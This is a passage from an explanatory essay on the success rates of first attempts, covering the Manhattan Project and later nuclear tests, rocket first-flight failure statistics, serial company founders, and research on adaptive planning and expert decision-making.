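The project's leaders often did not know which method would work, so they funded several at once. They pursued both materials that could fuel a bomb: uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and plutonium, which reactors produce. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, engineers built three kinds of plant to separate uranium-235. None worked well enough alone, so by 1945 the engineers were running them in series, feeding the output of one into the next.

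The reactors grew in steps. Fermi's first reactor ran at half a watt, a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge followed, and the first full-size plutonium reactor started at Hanford, in Washington State, in September 1944. Within hours of reaching high power it began to shut down, because the reaction was producing a form of xenon gas that absorbs the neutrons a chain reaction needs. The smaller reactors had not run at high enough power to show the problem. But engineers at DuPont, the chemical company that built the reactor, had added about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and filling these with fuel solved the problem.

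Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, originally planned to use a gun design for both uranium and plutonium. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of fuel into another to start the chain reaction, and artillery engineers already understood much of the technology. In the spring of 1944, tests on the first plutonium from the pilot reactor showed that it gave off too many stray neutrons. In a plutonium gun, the chain reaction would have started too early and blown the bomb apart with little effect. The laboratory gave up the plutonium gun that July and moved most of its effort to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough for a chain reaction. A small group had been working on this much less familiar design since 1943.

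An atomic bomb needs a minimum amount of fuel, so the laboratory could not try out a miniature version and tested the parts instead. Teams set off explosives around cores of ordinary metal and recorded what happened with X-rays and other instruments. Others fired dummy projectiles from the gun. The physicist Otto Frisch dropped a slug of uranium compound through a larger assembly, and together they could sustain a chain reaction for a fraction of a second. Bomber crews practised with dummy bombs of the right shape and weight.

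Scientists at Los Alamos still did not trust the implosion bomb enough to use it without a full test. In May 1945 staff exploded about 100 tons of ordinary explosive at the desert test site to practise and to calibrate their instruments. Two days before the full test, an experiment on a copy of the explosive assembly seemed to show that the bomb would fail. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theorists, worked through the night and found that the measurement could not have distinguished a good implosion from a bad one. The scientists' bets on the size of the explosion ranged from zero to 45 kilotons (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT). On 16 July the device exploded with a force of about 21 kilotons.

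The laboratory never tested the uranium bomb as a whole, because the design was simpler, the parts had worked repeatedly, and Oak Ridge had made only enough uranium-235 for one bomb. The bomb's first full trial was the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August, where it exploded with a force of about 15 kilotons. An implosion bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki three days later. The two bombs had killed more than 100,000 people by the end of the year.

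The Manhattan Project detonated three bombs, and all three worked. That record excludes the plutonium gun, which the laboratory dropped before trying to detonate one. It also reflects resources that few first attempts could match, since the project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost about two billion dollars at the time.

### The first tests of later states

Seven other states have openly tested a bomb since 1945. Each was building its first, but all of them knew from the start that a bomb could work, and most had more specific help.

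| State | First test | Estimated force (kilotons) | What its builders could draw on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 22 | Spies' reports on the American implosion bomb |
| Britain | October 1952 | 25 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | February 1960 | 60–70 | Some scientists from a wartime project in Canada |
| China | October 1964 | 22 | Soviet advisers and equipment until 1960 |
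| India | May 1974 | 12 claimed, outside estimates often lower | A Canadian-supplied reactor |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | About 40 claimed, outside estimates near 10 | Stolen Dutch centrifuge designs, Chinese help |
| North Korea | October 2006 | Under 1 | Scientists trained in the Soviet Union |

All seven succeeded if success means any nuclear explosion. North Korea's first test clearly fell short of its expected yield, which the country had reportedly told China would be about 4 kilotons. Its 2009 test was several times stronger than the first, and its 2017 test exceeded 100 kilotons.

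Experienced countries have had bad surprises too. The second American weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, expected at least 1.5 kilotons from its first test in 1953 and got about 0.2. A year later, Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb that it expected to produce about 6 megatons (6,000 kilotons). It produced 15, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout from the larger explosion sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

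The table also leaves out states that never reached a test. South Africa built six gun-type bombs and dismantled them around 1990 without testing one, and most experts believe Israel has bombs too. With these two, ten states have built the bomb. Others worked on it and stopped. Germany decided in 1942 against an industrial programme. Sweden gave up its plans in the 1960s, and South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure. War and inspections ended Iraq's programme in the 1990s, and Libya surrendered its equipment in 2003. If only these six count as failures, ten of 16 programmes succeeded, or 63%. Including more marginal efforts, such as Brazil's or Yugoslavia's, would lower the figure.

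States usually stop because of politics, cost or foreign pressure, so the 63% figure doesn't measure engineering skill alone. But it is more relevant to a government deciding whether to begin than the near-perfect record of first tests, which covers only governments that had a device they were willing to explode.

### How often new rockets fail

Rockets give a larger sample, since dozens of new types have flown. They also leave little room for error. An aircraft that loses an engine can often glide to a landing, while a rocket that loses one usually crashes (Day 2006). The space historian Dwayne Day wrote *Our rockets always blow up* after the first flight of SpaceX's Falcon 1 failed in March 2006, to correct the belief that first flights nearly always fail. He listed each rocket family's first attempt to reach orbit, starting with the rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957, and found 25 successes,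 two partial successes and 21 failures.

Four other counts cover different periods and kinds of rocket. *First flight facts*, a reply to Day in The Space Review, covers rockets worldwide that did not derive directly from an existing one. *Analysis and Data* (2013), by the launch-database company Seradata, covers "brand new" rockets. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), a non-profit that advises the American government on launches, gives a figure for small rockets. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) estimates the risk for new NASA rockets and gives the lowest failure rate.

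| Count | Flights included | Failures | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross and Vesely | First and second flights by experienced American developers, 1980–2017 | 15 of 151 | 10% |
| The Aerospace Corporation | First flights of small rockets | 4 of 11 | 36% |
| Day | First orbital attempt of each family, 1957–2006 | 21 of 48, plus 2 partial | 44% |
| The Space Review | First flights of new rockets, 1980 to March 2002 | 14 of 29 | 48% |
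| Seradata | First flights of brand-new rockets, 1990–2013 | 11 of 22 | 50% |

Much of the difference comes from how each source defines a "new" rocket. Cross and Vesely count a rocket as new if it has a new engine, a different upper stage or a different set of boosters. Their list includes 29 versions of the Delta rocket, most of which flew with hardware that had already worked. They also exclude developers with fewer than five successful launches. Seradata excludes most modified rockets, though it lists three versions of the European Ariane 5 separately.

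"Failure" can also mean anything from an explosion on the launch pad to a healthy satellite in a slightly wrong orbit. The Space Review reports that about 6% of the roughly 2,500 launches between 1980 and about 2006 failed in the broad sense of not doing their job, and about half of the failures never reached any orbit.

It is less clear that the period matters. Seradata suggests that new rockets are becoming more reliable, because only three of the ten since 2000 failed on their first flight. Subtracting these from its totals leaves eight failures among the twelve new rockets of the 1990s. If the decade made no difference, chance would produce a drop at least as large as this one, from 67% to 30%, about one time in ten.

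The rockets on Day's list have very different histories. Hill (2006), in *First flight success isn’t the whole story*, noted that more than a third of the successes came from missiles or other rockets that had already flown. The Atlas B succeeded on its first orbital flight, but the Atlas A missile it came from had succeeded only on its third try. Hill reasonably infers that building on an earlier rocket probably helps, but he traced this history only for the successes. Some of the failures also built on earlier rockets, including the Thor Able, which used the Thor missile as its first stage. Measuring the benefit would require sorting both the successes and the failures by whether they came from earlier rockets.

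### Adding up the risk of a first flight

Cross and Vesely show how engineers can estimate the risk of a rocket that has never flown. For a hypothetical two-stage rocket, they look up how often each kind of part failed on the first two flights of earlier American rockets, then account for how many of each part the new rocket has.

| Part | Failures per number flown | Number on this rocket | Chance that at least one fails |
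| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avionics (electronics and software) | 2 of 151 | 1 | 0.0132 |
| First-stage liquid-fuel engines | 2 of 203 | 3 | 0.0293 |
| Solid-fuel boosters | 1 of 161 | 2 | 0.0124 |
| Upper-stage engines | 3 of 148 | 2 | 0.0402 |
| Separation of the stages | 3 of 220 | 1 | 0.0136 |
| Release of the fairing (the protective nose cone) | 3 of 149 | 1 | 0.0201 |
| Steering of the engines | 1 of 512 | 7 | 0.0136 |

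The first-stage engines are an example of how the last column is calculated. Each engine has a 2/203, or 0.00985, chance of failing. The chance that all three work is therefore 0.99015³, or 0.9707, and the chance that at least one fails is 0.0293.

Adding up the column gives 0.142, which is slightly too high because the sum counts a flight twice if two parts fail. Multiplying the chances that each part works gives 0.866, so the chance that at least one part fails is 0.134, or about one in 7.5. This is higher than the average of 10% because the hypothetical rocket is more complicated than most. The estimate is rough, since no part in the table failed more than three times.

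The estimate falls quickly as the rocket flies. After one flight without a failure it is 0.070, after two 0.048, after five 0.024 and after ten 0.013. The published figures closely fit a simple formula, in which *n* is the number of flights so far, all without failure:

chance of failure on the next flight = 0.147 / (1.094 + *n*)

The original estimate carries about as much weight as one flight, so a single success nearly halves the estimated risk. The success is strong evidence that the design has no major fault. A rocket that had failed once would have a much higher estimated risk.

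Cross and Vesely then treat the solid boosters, the upper-stage engines and part of the steering as if they had already made five flights on other rockets, which lowers the risk of the first flight from 0.134 to about 0.09. If the developer could find and correct every hidden defect before launch, the first flight would be about as safe as the eleventh, with a risk of 0.013.

Developers' predictions have often been too close to that ideal. Cross and Vesely wrote the paper because standard risk analysis, which describes a mature rocket, had badly underestimated early failures. They attribute those failures to design errors, poor quality control and faulty installation, among other causes, and note that engineers can do only limited testing of an entire rocket before it flies.

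### New and experienced developers

The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches in the United States, needs to estimate how likely new rockets are to fail so it can protect people on the ground. According to its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005), developers who had never launched a rocket successfully failed in 8 of 11 launches of new rockets (73%) worldwide between 1980 and 2002, while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18 (28%). Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in this direction only about one time in 40.

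To count as experienced, a developer needed at least one rocket with an estimated failure chance of 33% or less. In the FAA's reference table, a rocket with two successes in two flights qualifies, at 28%. Because developers with very little experience could count as experienced, the gap between complete beginners and veterans may be larger than the gap between the FAA's two groups.

In The Space Review's figures for about the same period, beginners failed on 73% of their first flights, 57% of their second and 33% of their third. Some of this improvement is learning, but many new companies closed after failing twice, so the companies that reached a third flight were probably better to begin with. Experienced developers didn't improve immediately, failing on 33% of first flights and 38% of second flights.

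Some developers also choose to accept more failures. In its draft circular *Probability of Failure Analysis*, the FAA says that companies with a "fail fast, fail forward" approach generally have more early failures than those that follow traditional American government practice and try to remove weaknesses before launch. A company that can afford to lose a few rockets may learn faster by flying them, so its failure rate partly reflects its strategy. The FAA therefore tells applicants to compare a new rocket with past rockets whose developers had similar experience, methods and safety practices. It does not count amateur rocketry as similar experience for an orbital launch.

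Recent first flights fit the older pattern, loosely. From January 2025 to September 2026, 13 largely new rockets made their first attempt to reach orbit, and eight succeeded. (This leaves out new versions of existing rockets, such as the Ariane 64, but includes three Long March rockets that were mostly new designs despite their old name.)

| Developer's history | Reached orbit | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
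| Had reached orbit before | Zhuque-3, Long March 12A, Kinetica 2, Long March 12B, Long March 10B, Pallas-1 | Ceres-2, Tianlong-3 |
| Had never reached orbit | New Glenn, Vikram-1 | Spectrum, Eris, Hanbit-Nano |

Experienced developers succeeded six times out of eight and beginners twice out of five. The two beginners that succeeded, the companies behind New Glenn and Vikram-1, had already flown smaller suborbital rockets, but so had the company behind Hanbit-Nano, which failed. All three failures by beginners came in 2025, which Wall, in *Launch Newcomers Flood 2026 Calendar With Orbital Ambition*, calls a difficult year for newcomers.

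The failure of a single part could ruin these flights. According to the Ars Technica newsletter *Rocket Report*, a vent valve on the German rocket Spectrum opened by accident soon after liftoff and the rocket lost control. Spectrum reached orbit on its second flight, in September 2026. A later issue of *Rocket Report* notes that Australia's Eris flew for 14 seconds, which its maker called a partial success. The launch-tracking page *Tianlong-3 Y1* (2026) attributes that Chinese rocket's failure to an engine nozzle that broke about 33 seconds into the flight. The rocket had nine engines, partly so that it could survive the loss of one.

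These results also depend on the choice of goal. New Glenn, Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A reached orbit but failed to land their first stages for reuse, so a stricter definition of success would make them failures. The table omits Russia's Soyuz-5, also called Irtysh, because it did not try for orbit. *Irtysh maiden flight* (2026) lists its April 2026 flight as a successful suborbital debut that ended in the Pacific as planned.

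### Testing the parts

The first bombs and rockets suggest that builders can turn one unprecedented attempt into many familiar ones by testing the parts separately. Nobody had flown a Moon rocket before the American Saturn V, but engineers had fired each of its stages on the ground, including the first stage with all five engines running. The rocket succeeded on its first flight, in November 1967. The Soviet N-1, built for the same purpose, had 30 engines in its first stage, and its builders never fired the complete stage before launch. All four N-1 flights between 1969 and 1972 failed while the first stage was still running. The Soviet programme also had less money and less time, so the difference in testing probably explains only part of the result.

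Testing parts separately helps much less when they affect one another. Hill points out that some of a rocket's systems cannot run together until it leaves the ground. Cross and Vesely give their hypothetical rocket no credit for earlier experience with stage separation, fairings or software, because its designs for all three are new.

A proven part can also fail in new conditions. The first Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds after launch in 1996 because it reused guidance software that had worked well for years on the Ariane 4. The new rocket picked up sideways speed faster, and one number grew too large for the software to store. Reusing the software had seemed to reduce risk. The FAA gives the space shuttle Challenger as another example. Engineers had seen hot gas leak past the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters before, and the leaks were related to temperature, so the seals' record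 in warm weather was a poor guide to a launch on a freezing morning in January 1986.

Testing a coup plan can also expose it. A plotter who wants to know whether a regiment will join him has to ask someone in it, and that person may report him.

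## First-time company founders

Founders whose companies fail have usually lost some years and other people's money, but unlike most failed coup plotters, they can try again. Many do, and commercial databases record how their companies fare, so economists can compare thousands of cases.

The best-known comparison covers founders who raised venture capital, money that investment firms put into young companies in exchange for shares. About 21% of first-time founders later took their company to the stock market, compared with about 30% of founders who had already done so once. Previously successful founders therefore did better, but most did not repeat that success with their next company.

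### How often founders succeed

These figures come from *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010), which covers 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that had raised venture capital by 2000. A company counted as a success if, by December 2007, it had listed its shares on a stock exchange or filed to do so. Of the founders, 708 started more than one company, for a total of 1,037 second or later ventures.

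Counting only start-ups that go public as successes is a strict definition. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, studied investors using a different database, in which 14% of start-ups went public and 43% either went public or were bought by another company. A founder who sells a company for a comfortable sum counts as a success only under the broader definition. Gompers and colleagues report similar findings when they count acquisitions too, so the definition seems to affect the overall success rate much more than the gap between new and experienced founders.

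Without adjustment, 25.3% of first ventures and 29.1% of later ones succeeded. People who founded several companies had a higher success rate with their first, at 36.7%, but they probably did not get worse with practice. About 12% of founders whose first company succeeded started another in the data, compared with only about 7% of those whose first company failed (calculated from the published totals). Repeat founders therefore include an unusually high share of people whose first company did well, some of them through luck, and their later results fall back towards the average.

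Repeat founders differ from first-timers in other ways, such as working more often in California and raising money from more experienced investors. Gompers and colleagues used regressions to compare the two groups while holding constant the year, the industry, the company's age and stage of development, the funding round, and whether the company was based in California or Massachusetts. The regressions also controlled for how many companies its most experienced investor had backed before, relative to other investors that year. The table gives the predicted success rates.

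| What the model compares | First-timers | Failed before | Succeeded before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders | 20.9% | 21.8% | 30.3% |
| Companies | 17.1% | 21.3% | 30.7% |
| Companies with the same investor | 17.5% | 18.7% | 28.9% |

In the first row, a company with three founders counts three times. In the second, each company counts once and goes in the last column if any of its founders had succeeded before. The third row compares companies that raised money from the same investment firm, which removes differences between investors that a count of past deals would miss. An earlier success adds 9 to 14 percentage points, depending on the row.

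Many accounts give success rates of 18% for first-time founders and 20% for those who failed before. These figures appear in the introduction to an earlier draft under the same title, by Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2008), and seem to come from its version of the third row. Lerner, one of the four economists, repeated them in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (2010), although the introduction to the published version of the draft gives 21% and 22%.

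These rates all overstate the chances of someone who is only thinking of starting a company, because every company in the sample had already persuaded a professional investor. They may also somewhat understate the value of experience. The database omits earlier companies that never raised venture capital, so some of its "first-timers" had run a business before. Gompers and colleagues also suspect that the very best founders don't return, because they are too rich or too busy with the company they have.

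*Returns of Firms Founded by Serial Entrepreneurs* (Pang, 2023), a student poster from Wesleyan University, measures investors' returns and shows the same pattern. Previously successful founders did better than one-time founders, whose companies lost money on average.

### Learning or talent

Gompers and colleagues conclude that experience by itself does not improve a founder's odds. If founders learned a great deal just from running a company, those who failed should do noticeably better on their next attempt. In the founder-level model they gained less than one point, with a margin of error running from a loss of about three points to a gain of about four. In the company-level model they gained about four points, but only about one when companies with the same investor are compared.

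Differences in talent can also produce a gap like the observed one, without any learning. Suppose that a fifth of founders are strong and have a 48% chance of success, that everyone else has a 14% chance, and that these chances never change. Of 1,000 first-timers, 96 strong founders and 112 others would succeed, a rate of 21%. On a second attempt, those who succeeded the first time would succeed 30% of the time, because nearly half of them are strong, while those who failed would succeed 18% of the time.

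The first two results match the real founder-level figures, but founders who had failed actually succeeded about 22% of the time. Learning could explain the difference, but so could investors refusing to fund the worst of the founders who failed, which is what Gompers and colleagues suspect. The similar success rates of failed founders and first-timers are therefore weak evidence that people learn nothing from failure. Learning would have to be measured more directly, for example with a trial that teaches some founders, but not others, how to test their ideas.

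### Timing

Some of the success that looks like a founder's talent is due to the industry and the year the company was founded. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985.

Gompers and colleagues split the result of each repeat founder's first company into two parts. The first, which they call market timing, is the success predicted from the company's industry and year. The second, which they call managerial skill, is how much better or worse the company did than that prediction, though this also includes the quality of the idea. The two parts predict the next company's success about equally well. Founders at the 75th percentile for market timing had an expected success rate of 30.5% in their second company, against 23.7% for those at the 25th percentile. For managerial skill, the rates were 30.5% and 23.4%.

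They also argue that timing is a skill, because founders who chose a good industry and year once tended to do so again, and luck would not repeat itself. This is the weakest part of their case. The link between how well founders timed their first company and their next falls by about three-quarters after controlling for the year, and is no longer distinguishable from zero after also controlling for the industry. About 60% of repeat founders stayed in the same industry, and the sample ends at the height of the internet boom, so someone who kept founding computer companies through the 1990s would seem to have timed the market well twice.

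### Reputation and early luck

An early success can also help a founder by changing what other people do. Engineers may not want to join a start-up, and customers may not want to depend on its product, unless others do the same. If they all expect a founder who has succeeded before to succeed again, they commit, and the company becomes more likely to succeed even if the first success was luck. Singh found much the same coordination problem among officers deciding whether to join a coup.

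*Skill vs. Luck in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2006) attributed a large part of founders' success to skill. In later versions of the paper, Gompers and colleagues say that other people's beliefs about a founder's skill matter too. Their main evidence is that founders whose first company was well timed later outperformed rivals in the same industry and year, while founders who had outperformed their rivals did not later choose better times. If good timing and good management were both signs of the same talent, each should predict the other. Gompers and colleagues think it more likely that a well-timed first company attracts better staff and customers to the second.

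The effect of investor experience fits this account. A first-time founder's predicted success rate was 20.9% with a highly experienced investor and 14.3% with a less experienced one. For founders who had failed before, the rates were 25.9% and 17.7%. For founders who had already succeeded, the investor's experience made almost no difference (32.2% and 31.6%), perhaps because they had their own contacts and reputation and didn't need an investor's. But the result also fits the talent explanation, since experienced investors are no better than others at spotting talent that is already on public record.

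Gompers and colleagues also considered whether previously successful founders did better because they had more money. That seems unlikely, because they raised outside funds earlier than other founders and their companies took no longer to go public. None of the explanations easily accounts for the fact that investors did not pay more for shares in these founders' companies, although those companies were clearly more likely to succeed.

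Nanda and colleagues looked for luck more directly by following American venture capital investments made between 1961 and 2008, with outcomes up to 2016. For each additional company that went public among an investment firm's first ten investments, the share of its later investments that went public was about 1.5 percentage points higher, on a base of about 20%. Roughly half of this advantage disappeared when they compared only investments made in the same year, state, industry and stage of growth.

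They then replaced each firm's own early record with the average record of other investors who had backed different companies of the same kind at the same time. If the advantage came from a firm's special skill at choosing or nurturing companies, the estimate should have shrunk, because other investors' results can't reflect that skill. It was just as large. Firms with early successes were no better than others at choosing new industries and regions, but early success did change the deals open to them. They joined larger groups of investors and invested in later rounds of funding, when it was clearer which companies would do well, and this explained most of what remained of their advantage.

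The advantage had mostly disappeared by a firm's sixtieth investment, which took three or four funds and often a decade or more. A lucky start can therefore look like skill for a long time. Founders may differ more in ability than investors do, but hardly any start enough companies for early luck to average out. Nanda and colleagues also tested timing more strictly than Gompers and colleagues did, because they looked at firms entering fields that were new to those firms.

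### Shops, and people who know the trade

Few companies raise venture capital, and those that do are unusual. Lafontaine and Shaw (2016), in *Serial Entrepreneurship*, studied every retail goods and services establishment opened in Texas between 1990 and 2011. People who had opened more than one business ran 25.6% of them, and owners with earlier experience kept their next business open for longer. Staying open is much easier than going public, but it is the outcome most shopkeepers care about. Experience may also carry over better in retail, where a second shop faces many of the same problems as the first.

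People can gain useful experience without founding anything. *When It Comes to Entrepreneurs, Youth Isn't Everything*, published by the NBER, an American economics research organisation, summarises a study of 2.7 million American founders who had hired at least one employee. Their average age when they started the company was 42. The published version of the study, *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020), reports that the founders of the fastest-growing one in a thousand companies were 45 on average. Founders who had already worked in their company's specific industry succeeded at much higher rates.

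This is a correlation, and people with long careers also have more savings and know more potential customers. But it is a bigger clue to what first-timers rely on than the comparison of first and second companies. Gompers and colleagues cite two earlier findings that agree with it. Many founders of fast-growing American companies got the idea while working for someone else, and medical device start-ups did better when their founders had come from prominent companies. A typical successful first-timer, like Albuquerque, had never founded a company before but had worked in the industry for years.

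Experience helped founders far less than it helped rocket developers. An earlier success lowered a founder's chance of failure by about nine percentage points, while the gap between inexperienced and experienced developers in the FAA's count was 45 points. One likely reason is that a rocket company keeps its engineers, its factory and often its engines from one design to the next. A founder usually starts the second company about five years after the first, with a new product and new staff, and competitors may also have learned from the first company.

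## How first-timers adapt when a plan fails

Castro, Cortés and the scientists at Los Alamos all succeeded after changing their first plans. Castro switched from storming barracks to small raids, Cortés besieged and captured Tenochtitlan after failing to rule it through its emperor, and Los Alamos replaced its plutonium gun design with implosion. These cases suggest that people succeed at unfamiliar ventures less by planning well than by noticing early that a plan is failing and changing it.

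Adaptive planning is a cycle of four steps. The planner acts, preferably on a small scale, compares the result with what she expected, revises her picture of the situation, and acts again. Revising the picture is the hardest step. A shopkeeper whose new product isn't selling can cut the price, which changes only her next move, or she can ask whether the people walking past her shop want that kind of product at all. The cycle also needs some planning, because without an expectation the planner has nothing to compare the result with.

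### Teaching founders to test their ideas

The best experimental evidence comes from company founders. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomised trials covering 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. The first trial, with 116 Italian start-ups, was published earlier as *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020). Founders in the three later trials averaged about two and a half years of entrepreneurial experience, so many were beginners or close to it.

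Every founder took a free training course, where the same instructors taught both groups the same tools, including a one-page chart of a company's customers, costs and sources of income. The control group used the chart as an overview of the business. The other group had to explain why each part of it would create value for customers, turn the explanation into predictions, and test them. One founder who sold electronics believed that his customers knew little about technology and only wanted their problem solved. He predicted that memory cards would sell better if he advertised them for specific devices. When he tried it, those cards sold much better than the rest and grew to a third of his business.

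Over a follow-up of 9 to 16 months, 34% of all the firms gave up their project. The training raised the chance of giving up by about 10 percentage points, and trained founders stopped 2.7 weeks earlier on average. Camuffo and colleagues explain this with a decision rule. After testing an idea, a founder estimates its chance of success and goes ahead if the estimate is above her threshold. Suppose the threshold is 30% and the idea now looks like a 20% chance. She switches to her next idea if she expects it to have a 40% chance, but stops if she expects only 25%. Training could make founders better at finding the next idea, which would reduce stops, or more doubtful about all their ideas, which would increase them. Stops increased, so the doubt seems to have had the larger effect.

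The results on changes of direction are less stable. In the first trial, trained founders made more major changes to their product or choice of customers, but this did not replicate in any of the three later trials. In the pooled data, training raised the chance of changing direction exactly once by about 8 percentage points and lowered the chance of doing so more than twice by about 4, which would fit efficient learning. But Camuffo and colleagues noticed this pattern only in the larger sample, after the original result had failed to replicate, so it needs a separate test.

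Trained firms also earned about €7,000 more, against an average of about €15,800 for all firms. This estimate is fragile because revenues were so uneven. One firm earned nearly €1.5 million, which alone moved its group's average by about €3,900. A simple comparison of two groups of 380 such firms would typically be off by around €6,000. The published analysis, which allows for similarities among firms that shared an instructor, reports a smaller error.

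The trials establish that a short course can teach people to abandon a plan sooner. They can't show what the abandoned projects would have earned, so we can't tell from them whether more stopping is a good result.

### Whether a written plan helps

Researchers who study business plans have usually counted giving up as a bad outcome. Delmar and Shane (2003), in *Does business planning facilitate the development of new ventures?*, found that planning made founders less likely to disband their venture and helped them develop products faster. The evidence for testing, however, includes more closures. Both findings could be true, since a plan may keep a founder from quitting in confusion, while a test may give her a good reason to quit.

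The planning result is in dispute. Honig and Samuelsson (2014), in *Data replication and extension*, re-examined it with 623 new ventures they followed from 1998 to 2010, and criticised the earlier work. Delmar (2015), in *A Response to Honig and Samuelsson (2014)*, replied that most of their claims were incorrect. Davidsson (2015), in a commentary also titled *Data replication and extension*, notes that the exchange grew out of two papers that drew different conclusions from the same data set.

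Founders who write plans differ from those who don't, which makes the effect of planning hard to measure. Greene and Hopp (2017), in *Are formal planners more likely to achieve new venture viability?*, followed 1,088 people who were starting a business, of whom 269 wrote a formal plan. Founders looking for outside money were 19 percentage points more likely to write one, and they were also more likely to end up with a viable business. Greene and Hopp therefore matched each planner with a similar founder who had not planned. After matching, writing a plan raised the chance of a viable business by 10 to 15 percentage points. Only 22% of all the founders achieved viability.

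Matching can only remove differences that the researchers measured. Greene and Hopp calculated that an unmeasured trait would have to raise the odds of planning and of viability by more than 90% each to undo their result.

Planning appears to help founders about as much as training in testing does, although the two lines of research measure different outcomes and can't be ranked. This counts against the strong claim that adapting matters and planning hardly does. Greene and Hopp suggest that a plan may be useful because it organises a founder's improvising. The founders trained in testing were also planning in a sense, because each had to write down what she expected before she tested it.

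### Improvisation that is mostly recognition

Fire commanders seem to be good examples of people who adapt under pressure. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about demanding incidents they had handled. The researchers identified 156 moments at which a commander could have done more than one thing, and in 78% of them the commander decided in less than a minute.

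The commanders rarely felt that they were making decisions. They recognized a fire as a familiar type and knew from that what to do. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. The interviewers often had to suggest alternatives themselves, including ones that only a novice would consider. In later versions of the model, experts also imagine carrying out the first option that comes to mind, adjust it if they foresee a problem, and move on to another only if they can't fix it.

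Recognition also explains some decisions that look like improvisation. One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what seemed to be the source of the fire, with little effect. He noticed that the room was very hot and strangely quiet, and ordered everyone out without knowing why. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the source was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense. The researchers inferred that he had noticed a mismatch with the house fires he knew, in which heat, noise and the effect of water went together. Another commander expected white smoke within about 30 seconds of spraying the heart of a fire, and when none appeared he began to doubt that he knew where it was. Both men went through the adaptive cycle very quickly, but they knew what to expect only because they had seen so many fires.

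The study also includes one truly unfamiliar incident, a fire at an oil pumping station that took almost a week to contain. None of the others lasted more than 12 hours. At first, nobody was clearly in charge. The local officers had little relevant experience and eventually brought in consultants. The table compares the decisions in that fire with those in the other incidents.

| How the commander decided | Other incidents | Pumping station |
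| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognised a familiar type of situation | 117 (87%) | 10 (45%) |
| Compared two or more options | 10 (7%) | 8 (36%) |
| Worked out a new option | 7 (5%) | 4 (18%) |

Officers relied on recognition for less than half of their decisions in the unfamiliar fire, and they decided much more slowly. Both differences arose partly because they were deciding in groups and had more time. Overall, commanders worked out a new option in only 11 of the 156 cases. These figures depend on officers' memories and on coding that was not formally checked for reliability. However, the interviewers always looked for deliberate comparison first, so any bias from their questions probably made it look more common than it was.

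Klein later wrote a paper with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgment, to find out where they disagreed about experts, and they found that they agreed on nearly everything. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they argue that people develop reliable intuition only if their surroundings are regular enough to offer trustworthy cues and they have had enough practice to learn them. Chess is regular enough, and by one estimate a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Politics is less regular, and in a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts predicted distant political events no better than newspaper readers did.

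People can learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he was giving them the disease. Kahneman and Klein add that people can't tell from the inside whether an intuition comes from skill, so a first-timer may feel as sure as an expert. They consider the ability to recognize an abnormal situation a mark of real expertise, but someone who has never seen the normal situation can't do this.

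### Dörner's simulated towns and regions

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied people who had no experience of similar cases. From the 1970s he and his colleagues asked volunteers to run computer-simulated places. Twelve people governed Tanaland, a fictional African region of farmers and herders, and could order wells, fertiliser, medical care and much else. Most of them did well at first, but better food and medicine made the population grow until it outgrew the food supply, and most runs ended in famine.

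In a larger study, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of a small town called Lohhausen, with far more power than a real mayor has. Some towns prospered and others declined badly. The weaker mayors jumped from one problem to another and often gave orders without checking the results. Dörner called such decisions ballistic, because nobody can steer a cannonball after firing it. The better mayors asked why things were happening and checked their explanations, which is close to what Camuffo and colleagues taught their founders to do.

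Dörner also found that intelligence test scores did not predict who would do well. Later researchers, using simulations with clearer goals and better measures of performance, found that people with higher scores tend to do better. The link is moderate, so intelligence appears to help with unfamiliar systems but does not guarantee success.

Delay caused particular trouble. In another experiment, volunteers had to control the temperature of a cold store by turning a dial that took time to have an effect. Many saw no immediate change, turned the dial further, and then had to correct a large overshoot. Some came to believe rules about the dial that had nothing to do with how it worked.

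These experiments are artificial. The volunteers had a few hours, no colleagues who knew the place, and nothing to lose. A real governor would have advisers and would hear complaints long before a famine. But a coup plotter or the commander of a first invasion also has to act on a large system he only partly understands, and Dörner's results suggest that most people in that position don't revise their ideas fast enough without help.

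### What adapting requires

Adapting therefore seems to need feedback soon enough to act on, errors that the planner can survive, and slack, meaning spare time, money or people for another attempt. For example, the builders of the first Hanford reactor could overcome the unexpected xenon only because they had added spare fuel channels. The table gives rough judgments of how well each of the six kinds of venture meets these conditions.

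| Venture | Feedback | Survivable errors | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coups | Within hours, but only after the attempt has begun | Rarely | Almost none |
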